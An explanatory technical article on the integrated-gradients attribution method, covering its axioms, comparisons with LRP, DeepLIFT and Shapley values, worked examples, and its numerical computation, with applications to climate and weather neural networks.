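# Integrated gradients: its axioms, its computation, its failures, and its use in explaining climate and weather networks

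## What it means to attribute a network's prediction to its inputs

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It assigns each of the network's inputs a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the network's output at a reference input chosen by the user. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method with examples from image recognition, language and chemistry. Climate scientists and meteorologists now use it too, often on networks whose input is a map.

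Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained such a network on 70 of 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. The simulations share the same greenhouse gases, aerosols, volcanic eruptions and sunlight but start from slightly different conditions, so each one (an "ensemble member") has its own El Niños and its own warm and cold years. The network's input is a map of one member's average surface air temperature in one year, at 10,512 grid points. Its output is the global mean temperature for that year, averaged over the whole ensemble. The averaging cancels most of the natural variation and leaves the forced signal, the part of the change that comes from outside causes such as greenhouse gases. To predict this average from a single member, the network has to discount the effect of any El Niño on the map. On the ten members held back from training,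 its average error was about 0.07 °C, and for one member's map of the year 2022 its output was 15.4 °C, almost exactly the true value.

An attribution gives each grid point on the 2022 map a number for how much it contributed to the prediction of 15.4 °C. Sundararajan and colleagues define this contribution *relative to a baseline*, a second input used for comparison. They justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. When people call something a cause, they imagine what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. Plotted on the grid, the numbers form a heatmap, usually with red where an input raised the output and blue where an input lowered it.

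### Why ask, if the prediction is right

A network can make correct predictions by relying on spurious correlations. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes, 2022) uses the common name for such a network, a "clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioners for cues. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), citing Calude and Longo, notes that every data set contains some spurious correlations. Training on data alone does not prevent a network from using them. A good test score is weak evidence that the network has avoided them, because the test data usually come from the same source and contain the same correlations. The network can then fail when it is moved from simulated climates to the real one, or to a warmer one.

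Attribution also comes up in discussions of trust. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) points to storm warnings and crop yield projections as decisions that rest on model output, and forecasting centres are now starting to use networks to produce that output. A forecaster who can see that a rain forecast depended on moisture upwind can check that against experience. When a network performs badly, a heatmap may suggest what to fix.

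The more ambitious hope for attribution is to learn some physics. According to *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024), understanding often matters more than quantitative performance in climate physics, and a network that predicts well may have found a relationship nobody had noticed. But an attribution describes the network, which can rely on a region that merely varies with the real cause. At best, a heatmap supplies a hypothesis about the atmosphere that needs testing by other means.

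### The network as a function

For the purposes of attribution, a network is a function F that takes a list of inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and returns a number. The temperature network has n = 10,512. Inside it are two layers of units, eight in the first and five in the second. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the "bias"), and passes the sum z through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

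ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The unit's output is zero below the threshold and rises in a straight line above it. A final weighted sum of the five second-layer units gives the temperature. This network is tiny by current standards, but its first layer alone has 84,096 weights, so trying to explain a prediction by inspecting the weights is impractical.

As long as no ReLU unit crosses its threshold, every step in the network is linear, and so is the whole network. Near almost any map, it therefore behaves exactly like a weighted sum with one coefficient per grid point. These coefficients make up the gradient. The coefficient for grid point i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes per degree of warming at that point, with all other points held fixed. Software for training networks computes all 10,512 coefficients in a single backward pass. But if the map changes enough, some units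 switch on or off and the coefficients change, which causes most of the difficulty in attribution.

### Response and contribution

It helps to start with a model where the coefficients never change:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Two different things could count as the importance of input i here. One is the response to a small change, which is just wᵢ and is the same for every input map. The other is the contribution relative to a baseline x′, which is

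wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

that is, the response multiplied by how far the input actually is from the baseline. These contributions add up to the difference between y at the input and y at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The responses have no such total.

Responses and contributions can rank the inputs in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The second investment has the larger response, because each extra dollar in it adds $10 rather than $1.05. But if the person invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000, relative to investing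 nothing. Both rankings are correct, but the contributions explain where the money came from, while the responses show how to change the outcome. Similarly, a grid point with a large weight contributes nothing, relative to the long-term average, in a year when its temperature is exactly average.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff argue that attribution depends on a baseline even in a linear model, because taking wᵢxᵢ as the contribution of input i assumes a baseline of zero. For temperatures in degrees Celsius, that means comparing the world with one at freezing point everywhere.

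Signs also cause confusion. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) illustrates this with y = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where y is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), but the contributions relative to a baseline of zero are (1, 1), because the second input has a negative weight and a negative value. These contributions correctly attribute half of the 2 to each input. But if a scientist treats (1, 1) as a pattern and adds a little of it to the input, both inputs increase by the same amount and y does not change.

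Hui and colleagues count this as a failure. They work with a network that forecasts El Niño from ocean fields, and they want patterns that a scientist could use to push the forecast up or down. They propose a stricter definition, under which an explanation must be a coordinated pattern that reproduces the prediction by itself. That seems a reasonable goal, but it differs from accounting for each input's contribution to a prediction. A positive number on a heatmap means that the input, at its present value, raised the output, not that a higher value would raise it further. People reading heatmaps of temperature very easily mistake the first meaning for the second.

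### Choosing the number to explain

The discussion so far assumes a single output. A weather network outputs a whole forecast, with several variables at every grid point, and each of those values has its own gradient with respect to every input. The user therefore has to reduce the forecast to one number, called the target, before asking how much an input contributed to it.

In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure for a regional model with 21 variables or levels. They pick one output variable, such as rain, and average its forecast over a box around Paris. They differentiate this average with respect to one input field, such as the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. If the forecast is several steps ahead, the model has run repeatedly on its own output, and the derivative must pass back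 through every run. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) let users of the large weather model Aurora choose between a single location and the average over a latitude–longitude box. Their worked example is humidity about 1,500 metres above sea level around Zurich. In a classifier, the target is normally the score for one class, and practitioners tend to explain the raw score rather than the probability computed from it.

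Any differentiable operation can serve as the reduction, but the choice affects the attribution. If a rain band shifts from the west of the box to the east, the average may stay the same, and an attribution of the average will then give no weight to whatever moved the band. Higgs and colleagues avoid the reduction by computing a separate attribution for each output and adding up the absolute values, which discards the signs. This takes little computation for their three-variable test system but a lot for a global forecast.

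### What takes the place of the weights

Ancona and colleagues proved that several of the best-known attribution methods give the same result on a linear model, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) with a baseline of zero. Real networks have no fixed wᵢ, so the methods give different results, and one can think of most of them as different proposals for what to use in its place.

**Gradient maps**, also known as saliency maps, use the gradient at the input and leave out the distance from the baseline. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) made them popular for image classifiers. They measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, so they are not attributions in the sense used here, though people often present them as attributions. Meteorologists have long computed the same kind of quantity, called adjoint sensitivity, for physics-based models.

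**Input times gradient** multiplies the gradient for each input by that input's value, as in the investment example, with an implicit baseline of zero. The method takes little compute, but it assumes that the gradient at the input represents the gradient along the whole path from zero, which may be badly wrong. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with its threshold at 10. At an input of 11, the output and the gradient are both 1, so input times gradient assigns the input a contribution of 11.

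**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output value and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what they fed into that unit. The sharing rule has many variants, which can produce quite different heatmaps. With the basic rule, on a network whose only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, LRP gives the same result as input times gradient. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* mentions its use on GREMLIN, a network that estimates radar images, to identify the strategies the network had learned.

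**DeepLIFT**, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it runs the baseline through the network too and passes back differences between the two runs. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. For the ReLU with its threshold at 10 and a baseline of zero, the input changes by 11 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/11 and the contribution is 1, which matches the output.

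**Shapley values** come from game theory and need no gradients. The method switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order. If the function is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1, the output changes only at the second switch, so each input gets half the credit on average. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 15 or 20 inputs, so Shapley values for a map are approximated.

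Integrated gradients replaces wᵢ with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 for the first ten elevenths of the line and 1 for the rest, so the average is 1/11 and the contribution is again 1. The calculation doesn't require examining the network's internals. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for this choice from two axioms, one about inputs that affect the prediction and one about networks that compute the same function.

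### When there is no class boundary

Much of this methodology was developed for image classifiers, whose predictions are easier to explain. When a network labels a picture "cat", the natural question is why it chose "cat" and not something else. The network's decision threshold between the two provides a point of comparison, so nobody has to choose one. Higgs and colleagues add that class probabilities give at least some indication of the network's confidence.

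Most core tasks in weather and climate are regression tasks, where the output is a quantity, such as a temperature, with no threshold. *XpertAI* (2024) describes the resulting ambiguity. A user might want to know why a predicted value is above 50 or why it is above 0, and the model does not determine which question an explanation should answer.

Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show how much an attribution can depend on the reference value. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. If the price is measured from zero, the two bidders share the credit about equally, since either alone would have raised the price well above zero. If the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, the amount to explain is the extra 100, and all of it is due to the first bidder.

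Letzgus and colleagues object to bringing the threshold back by explaining the yes-or-no question "is the price above 1,000?", because too many functions give the same answer to it. For example, the price P and the function P²/1,000 cross 1,000 at the same point. But at a price of 1,100 the second function equals 1,210, so an explanation based on it would attribute 210 to the inputs when the seller gained 100.

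When a regression network predicts a temperature and the attributions are complete, each attribution is an amount in degrees Celsius, so a scientist can add up the contributions over the Southern Ocean and compare the total with that for Asia. A class score has no natural unit, so a heatmap of its contributions shows little more than which areas are brightest. The amounts in degrees can be interpreted only relative to the baseline. For the 2022 map, the attributions sum to 15.4 °C with a baseline of zero, but to 1.3 °C when the baseline is the average map for 1850–1880, for which the network's output is 14.1 °C.

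## The sensitivity and implementation-invariance axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they could not find an experiment that would identify a good attribution method. One existing test for image classifiers took the pixels with the largest attributions, changed their brightness at random, and measured how far the class score fell. A large fall was supposed to show that the attributions were right. But the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test measured how much of the attribution lay inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. A low share may not mean the method is wrong, since the network may use the surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for instance, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf.

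Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, the network, or the attribution method. Ancona and colleagues describe the same difficulty and add that judging heatmaps by eye makes it worse. People prefer heatmaps that match their expectations, which penalises a method that correctly shows a network doing something strange.

An axiom here is a property that any reasonable attribution method should have, stated precisely enough to prove whether a given method has it. The proof needs no data and holds for every network the axiom covers. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that this approach rules out artefacts of the method. That conclusion seems too strong, because the approach rules out only artefacts that violate one of the chosen axioms.

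### The sensitivity axiom

The sensitivity axiom has two parts:

- **Part (a):** if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature, and the predictions differ, then that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- **Part (b):** if the function does not depend on a feature at all, then that feature must get an attribution of zero.

Gradient maps fail part (a). Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

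f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At a baseline of 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and f is 0. At an input of 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and f is 1. The value of f rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole rise, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so input times gradient is zero as well.

The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2 and the integrated-gradients contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. DeepLIFT gives the same answer because the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 while the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a slope of 1/2.

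Flat regions of this kind are common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied several networks, including an image classifier, a language model and a network that screens molecules for drug discovery, and found that whole networks, not just single units, often flatten out, or "saturate", so an important input can have a tiny gradient. A network that outputs the probability of heavy rain must saturate as the probability approaches 1. Extra moisture then barely changes the output, even if moisture is the reason the probability is so high.

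Not every version of LRP avoids the problem caused by flat regions, although Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP and DeepLIFT both do. LRP's basic rule, which amounts to input times gradient on ReLU networks, assigns x zero attribution in this example.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods designed for image networks, also fail part (a). Like the gradient computation, both send a signal backward from the output to the inputs, but they treat ReLUs differently. The gradient computation passes the signal through a ReLU only if the unit was on. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes deconvolution as applying a ReLU to the backward signal, which sets negative signals to zero. Guided backpropagation passes the signal only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. In the example above, the ReLU's output enters f with a minus sign, so the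 backward signal is −1 and both methods set it to zero. They give x an attribution of zero at every input, even at x = 0.5, where the gradient is 1.

The counterexample in the 2017 paper has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1. Both methods still give x₂ zero attribution, because the signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is negative. A heatmap would not show an input that lowers the output through a connection like this. That would be a serious problem when explaining a network that estimates the forced signal, because the network discounts an El Niño by lowering its estimate when some regions are warm.

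### Implementation invariance

The second axiom, implementation invariance, requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input, whatever their internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to what happens in between. They also point out that a network often has more weights than it needs, so many different settings of the weights produce the same function. The setting that training reaches may depend on the random starting point. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) warns that attributions that violate the axiom may encode unimportant features of the model's structure.

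Some changes of this kind don't affect the attributions from any method discussed here. The temperature network computes the same function with its eight first-layer units in any of 40,320 orders. The function also stays the same if the weights and bias going into a ReLU unit are doubled and the weights coming out of it are halved. LRP and DeepLIFT give the same attributions after either change, but their attributions can differ between two networks that reach the same output through different intermediate steps.

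The pair in the 2017 paper consists of the two-input network above and a second one:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f and g differ only in that f subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. Two cases show that they are the same function.

1. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1. The outer ReLUs receive the same number, so f = g.
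2. If x₁ is less than 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, leaves both outer ReLUs with a number that is zero or below. So f = g = 0.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so the attributions must sum to 1. The straight line from the baseline to the input is (3t, t), with t going from 0 to 1. The output is zero until t = 1/2 and equals 2t − 1 after that. The gradient is (0, 0) on the first half of the line and (1, −1) on the second, so its average is (1/2, −1/2). Multiplying by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5. This calculation uses only the values of the function, so the attributions are the same for f and g.

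Sundararajan and colleagues report in an appendix that DeepLIFT and LRP agree with integrated gradients on f but give 2 and −1 on g. Their LRP figures match a rule that gives the biases no share of the prediction. If the biases get a share, LRP equals input times gradient on these networks and gives 3 and −1 for both f and g.

| Method | x₁ and x₂ in network f | x₁ and x₂ in network g |
|---|---|---|
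| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, no share for biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, biases get a share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

The version of LRP in the last row passes this test, but its attributions add up to 2 when the output changed by only 1. The same version gave zero in the one-input example. On ReLU networks, changing how LRP handles biases can therefore replace a failure of one axiom with a failure of the other.

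### Why finite differences depend on the wiring

Gradients do not have this problem because they obey the chain rule. If an input affects a hidden unit and the hidden unit affects the output, multiplying the two rates of change gives the rate of change of the output with respect to the input. The product is the same whatever the intermediate steps are (away from the isolated points where a ReLU switches). DeepLIFT also multiplies backward through the network, but it uses ratios of finite differences instead of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues say it fails because the chain rule does not hold for such ratios.

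The ratios do multiply correctly in a single chain of units, where each feeds only the next, because the change in the middle unit appears in one numerator and one denominator and cancels. The formula in the 2017 paper has this form, so it does not really show the problem. The ratios fail to multiply correctly when a unit combines several inputs that have passed through different units of their own.

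In network g, as the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the quantity inside the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3, and then climbs to 1. The outer unit is therefore off for the first half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the two endpoints, where both this quantity and the output go from 0 to 1, so it gives the unit a slope of 1. The inner ReLU on x₁ goes from 0 to 2 as x₁ goes from 0 to 3, so its slope is 2/3. The product of the slopes is 2/3, and x₁'s contribution is 3 × 2/3 = 2. Integrated gradients multiplies the two slopes at each point on the line and then averages the products. The units are both on only in the second half, where the product is 1, so the average is 1/2 and x₁'s contribution is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

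DeepLIFT's attributions differ between the two networks because the networks subtract the 1 in different places. In f, the subtraction happens at the outer unit, where DeepLIFT scales down the contributions of x₁ and x₂ by the same factor. In g, it happens on the branch that belongs to x₁, so it reduces only x₁'s attribution, and x₂ keeps its full −1. A user who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which attributions are right, because the two networks behave identically.

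The error may be small in practice. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers and found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well and ran faster. The exception was networks that multiply signals together, such as gated recurrent networks, where DeepLIFT's attributions may not add up to the right total.

Multiplication also causes trouble for LRP in transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent weather models. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the rule for products from *AttnLRP* (2024), a version of LRP made for transformers. At each multiplication, the rule gives half of the credit to each factor. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes it as (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 6 to each of the other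 inputs. If the network computes it as x₁(x₂x₃), the rule gives 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 8 to each input in both cases.

You et al. built two small networks that read handwritten digits, with the same weights but a different order of matrix multiplication. The AttnLRP attributions for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while those from integrated gradients agreed perfectly.

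*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports a much larger failure. It used image networks in which some regions of the image have no connection to the class score being explained, and added a layer with two new units whose effects cancel, so that the function stayed the same. The "z⁺" rule of LRP passes credit only to units that contribute positively. It therefore passed credit to only one of the new units, and almost all the credit ended up on the disconnected regions. This also breaks part (b) of the sensitivity axiom, since those regions cannot affect the score.

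### How little the axioms demand

Part (a) applies only when the input and the baseline differ in a single feature. The map for 2022 and the average map for 1850–1880 differ at nearly all 10,512 grid points, so part (a) doesn't constrain how a method divides the difference in the network's output among those points. Part (b) rarely applies either, because a trained network with tens of thousands of weights nearly always depends at least slightly on every input.

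Completeness, which implies part (a), does constrain the sum of the attributions in the general case. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them gets a non-zero attribution, without determining which.

A method can satisfy both axioms and still produce a worthless heatmap. Suppose a method goes down the list of grid points, assigns the whole difference in output to the first one that differs from the baseline and has any influence on the function, and assigns zero to the rest. It satisfies completeness and both parts of the sensitivity axiom, and it satisfies implementation invariance because it doesn't use the network's internals. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies their two axioms, and they add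 further conditions, including linearity and symmetry, to narrow the choice.

Ancona and colleagues define a stronger version of part (a), called Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of every group of n features to add up to the change in output when those features are removed. They proved that none of the methods they studied can satisfy this for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The product x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1) shows why. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, so each would need an attribution of 1. Removing both also lowers it by 1, so the two attributions would have to add up to 1, which is impossible when each feature has only one attribution.

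Implementation invariance is also limited, because it applies only to networks that give the same output for every input. Two networks trained from different random starting points may agree closely on all realistic temperature maps but disagree on other inputs. This is the case a climate scientist is most likely to meet, and the axiom does not require the two networks' attributions to match.

Implementation invariance also does not cover a change of units. If someone converts the input maps from degrees Celsius to kelvins and adjusts the first layer's biases so that every prediction stays the same, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives different attributions, because the baseline is now absolute zero. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) calls the missing property "input invariance" and lists integrated gradients among the methods that lack it. The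 two networks take different inputs and are different functions, so this does not violate implementation invariance. Converting the baseline along with the maps restores the original attributions, which suggests that the problem is more the habit of using zero than the method.

### The case for using the network's structure

Researchers who work on LRP mostly accept that it breaks implementation invariance, but they dispute how much this matters. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes LRP as explaining a prediction from a "message-passing point of view", which by design depends on the structure of the network. On this view, the hidden units carry information about how the network reached its answer, and a method that doesn't use them loses that information.

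The same work offers a partial remedy called canonization, which rewrites the network in a standard form that computes the same function before LRP is applied. For example, a layer that rescales its inputs can be merged with the linear layer before it. Two networks that differ only in whether these layers are merged then get the same attributions. You et al. note that existing canonization techniques do not fix the rules for attention in transformers.

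Another practical argument for LRP is that it takes a single forward and backward pass, whereas integrated gradients needs a gradient at many points along the line. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that because LRP does not rely on gradients, it avoids "gradient shattering", the tendency of gradients in deep networks to vary almost like noise between similar inputs. According to Letzgus and colleagues, a version of LRP with an adjustable parameter γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, is more robust than input times gradient and comes closer to Shapley values in practice. However, users have to set such parameters, and the choice can affect the results. In tests on three image networks, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) found that attributions became less faithful when γ was too low.

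The strongest evidence for the defenders may come from You and colleagues, who are critics of LRP's rules. They used BERT, a language model, to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, and compared each word's attribution with how much the output changed when they masked that word alone. The correlation was 0.52 for a version of LRP that treats the model's attention weights as constants, 0.22 for AttnLRP, and −0.05 for integrated gradients. In this test, the two methods that break implementation invariance did better than the one that satisfies it.

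Critics of LRP reply that a plausible heatmap may have little to do with what the network computes. One way to test this is to replace the weights in the network's later layers with random numbers, which ruins its predictions, and see whether the heatmap changes. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports that several versions of LRP failed this test, as did guided backpropagation and deconvolution. Of the methods tested that replace the gradient with their own backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. If methods that use a network's internal structure are insensitive to much of it, the defence of LRP is weaker.

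A more basic reply to the message-passing view is that no experiment on the inputs can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input. A difference between their attributions therefore cannot be information about how the output depends on the inputs, which is what a scientist reading a heatmap of temperature contributions wants to know. Canonization does not fully answer this, because someone still has to choose the standard form, and no property of the function makes f a better choice than g. But for someone who wants to know how a network works internally, the difference between f and g is real and worth reporting, and implementation invariance is the wrong requirement.

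You and colleagues regard implementation invariance as necessary but not sufficient. On their digit networks, integrated gradients passed the invariance test perfectly, yet its attributions had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing single pixels. The correlation for AttnLRP was close to zero. But as they acknowledge, deleting one pixel or word at a time can produce inputs unlike the training data, so these correlations may partly reflect how the networks respond to unnatural inputs.

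## The integral and how it is computed

Sundararajan and colleagues define the integrated-gradients attribution of input feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the network with the chosen target as its output. As α increases from 0 to 1, the expression x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the temperature network, suppose the baseline is the average map for 1850–1880 and the input is the map for 2022. At α = 0.5, the network receives a map on which every grid point has gone through half of its change from the baseline to 2022.

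The derivative is how much the network's output changes per degree when grid point i on that intermediate map warms slightly. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives its average along the line, because the interval has length 1. The factor in front of the integral is the actual temperature change at the grid point. If a grid point warmed by 2 °C and the average derivative there is 0.0001, its attribution is 0.0002 °C.

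### Why the attributions add up

Completeness follows from two standard results in calculus. Write h(α) for the target's value at position α on the line, so that h(0) = F(x′) and h(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of each feature's gradient times the rate at which that feature moves:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0). Integrating the right side one term at a time gives the sum of the attributions. Therefore

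Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof needs F to be reasonably smooth, and a ReLU network has kinks. The 2017 paper assumes only that F is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of points with zero total size. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. The integral of its slope is 0, so an attribution based on gradients would account for none of that rise.

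Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant K, the outputs at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. A network of linear layers and ReLUs meets this condition because it consists of finitely many operations, each with a bounded slope.

Integrated gradients also need F to be differentiable at almost every point of the line itself. The function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, so it has no gradient to integrate on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that in networks built from ReLUs, maxima and smooth functions, the kinks take up no volume in the input space, so a line normally crosses them rather than running along them.

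If the line runs along a kink, software still returns attributions, but they depend on how the network computes the function. Suppose the network computes the maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the software takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as is usual. The gradient on the line is then (1, 0), and x₁ gets all the attribution. If the network computes x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) instead, x₂ gets it all. So even integrated gradients can violate implementation invariance in practice, though exact ties of this kind are unlikely in measured data.

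Jumps in the output are a more serious problem than kinks. If a forecaster converts predicted rainfall into a warning level from 1 to 4, the level's slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Every attribution is then zero, even when the level rises from 1 to 3. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) encounters such step functions in banks' loss forecasts and recommends Shapley values for the discrete parts of a model. For rainfall, an easier solution is to explain the predicted amount instead of the warning level.

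### Three examples by hand

In a linear model, the gradient is the same all along the line, so the formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Adding a constant to the model doesn't change the attributions, because the constant cancels in the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

The one-input network from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has its kink at α = 0.5 when the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The exact attribution is 1.

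The product F = x₁ × x₂ is an example of a function whose inputs interact. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, 3). On the line between them, x₁ = 2α and x₂ = 3α.

- The gradient for x₁ is x₂, or 3α, with an average of 1.5. The attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The gradient for x₂ is x₁, or 2α, with an average of 1. The attribution is 3 × 1 = 3.

The two add up to 6, as they should. Input times gradient would give 6 to each input. Neither input could have raised the output without the other, and integrated gradients splits their joint effect equally. But the attributions don't show that there was a joint effect, because the linear function 1.5x₁ + x₂ has the same output at both points and gets the same attributions, 3 and 3.

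The split is equal only because each input enters the product once. The power in the wind is proportional to air density times the cube of wind speed, so from a baseline of zero, speed would get three quarters of the credit and density one quarter. The split also depends on the baseline. The moisture that wind carries is proportional to wind speed times humidity. If the wind rises from 5 to 15 metres per second while humidity rises from 8 to 10 grams per kilogram, the product rises from 40 to 150. Wind is credited with 90 of the increase, which is its change of 10 times the average humidity of 9 along the line. Humidity is credited with 20, which is its change of 2 times the average wind speed of 10. With a baseline of zero, each would get 75.

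### The algorithm

Few networks allow this kind of calculation by hand, so the usual method replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points:

1. Fix the target, which must be a single number, and the baseline.
2. Choose a number of steps m and build m points on the line, x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, 2, …, m.
3. Run the network on these points, in batches, and compute the gradient of the target with respect to every input feature at each one.
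4. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by the feature's difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the gap is too large, increase m and start again from step 2.

Using m steps takes roughly m times as much computation as one gradient, so 50 steps on the temperature network take 50 backward passes and produce all 10,512 attributions.

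This is a right-endpoint sum, because the points in step 2 lie at the right-hand end of each interval. In the one-input example, with the gradient at the kink counted as 0, five steps put the points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.4 and the attribution is 0.80, compared with the correct value of 1. The attribution is 0.96 with 50 steps and 0.993 with 300.

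### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) describes 200 steps from a black image as standard practice in work on images.

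The lower end of the 2017 range can be far too few steps. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) measured the error on about 40,000 photographs that the image classifier InceptionV3 had labelled correctly. With 16 steps, the sum of the attributions missed the correct total by 71% on average. The average error was 37% with 32 steps, 17% with 64, and still 6.6% with 128.

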